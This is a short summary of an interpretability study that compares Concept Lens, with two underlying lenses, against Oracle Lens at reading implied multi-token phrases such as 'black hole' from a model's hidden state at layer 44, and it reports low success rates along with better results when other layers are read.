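Comparisons between readouts are clearest when every method reads the same vector. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) compares methods this way in Qwen3.6-27B, using 2,400 sentences that imply a phrase without stating it. One describes the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. To complete it with "event horizon", the model should first represent the implied phrase, "black hole".

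The researchers' own method, Concept Lens, builds candidate phrases from the words that a lens ranks highly, then scores each phrase against the hidden state. They ran it with the Jacobian lens and with R-lens, a variant designed to work better in early layers, which gave two readouts. The third was Oracle Lens, a trained reader that writes descriptions. All three read the state after layer 44 and could return ten outputs.

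| Readout | Phrase appears in an output | An output is exactly the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Lens with the Jacobian lens | 1.08% | 1.08% |
| Concept Lens with R-lens | 2.79% | 2.79% |
| Oracle Lens | 2.17% | 0.38% |

Oracle Lens looks much worse under the exact criterion because it writes descriptions rather than labels. Under the looser criterion, it found the phrase in about 52 sentences, compared with 67 for the better version of Concept Lens. This difference is too small to rank the two methods confidently, and the comparison does not include an untrained inspection prompt.

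All the scores are low, probably because of the layer being read. The public version of Oracle Lens reads only this state, but the first words of the phrases become readable mainly around layers 50 to 60. When a top-ten ranking at any of 52 layers counted as a success, Concept Lens succeeded on 23.1% of sentences with the Jacobian lens and 40.3% with R-lens. Some of the remaining failures may occur because the model never represented what the sentence implies, such as a black hole, rather than because the readout missed it.
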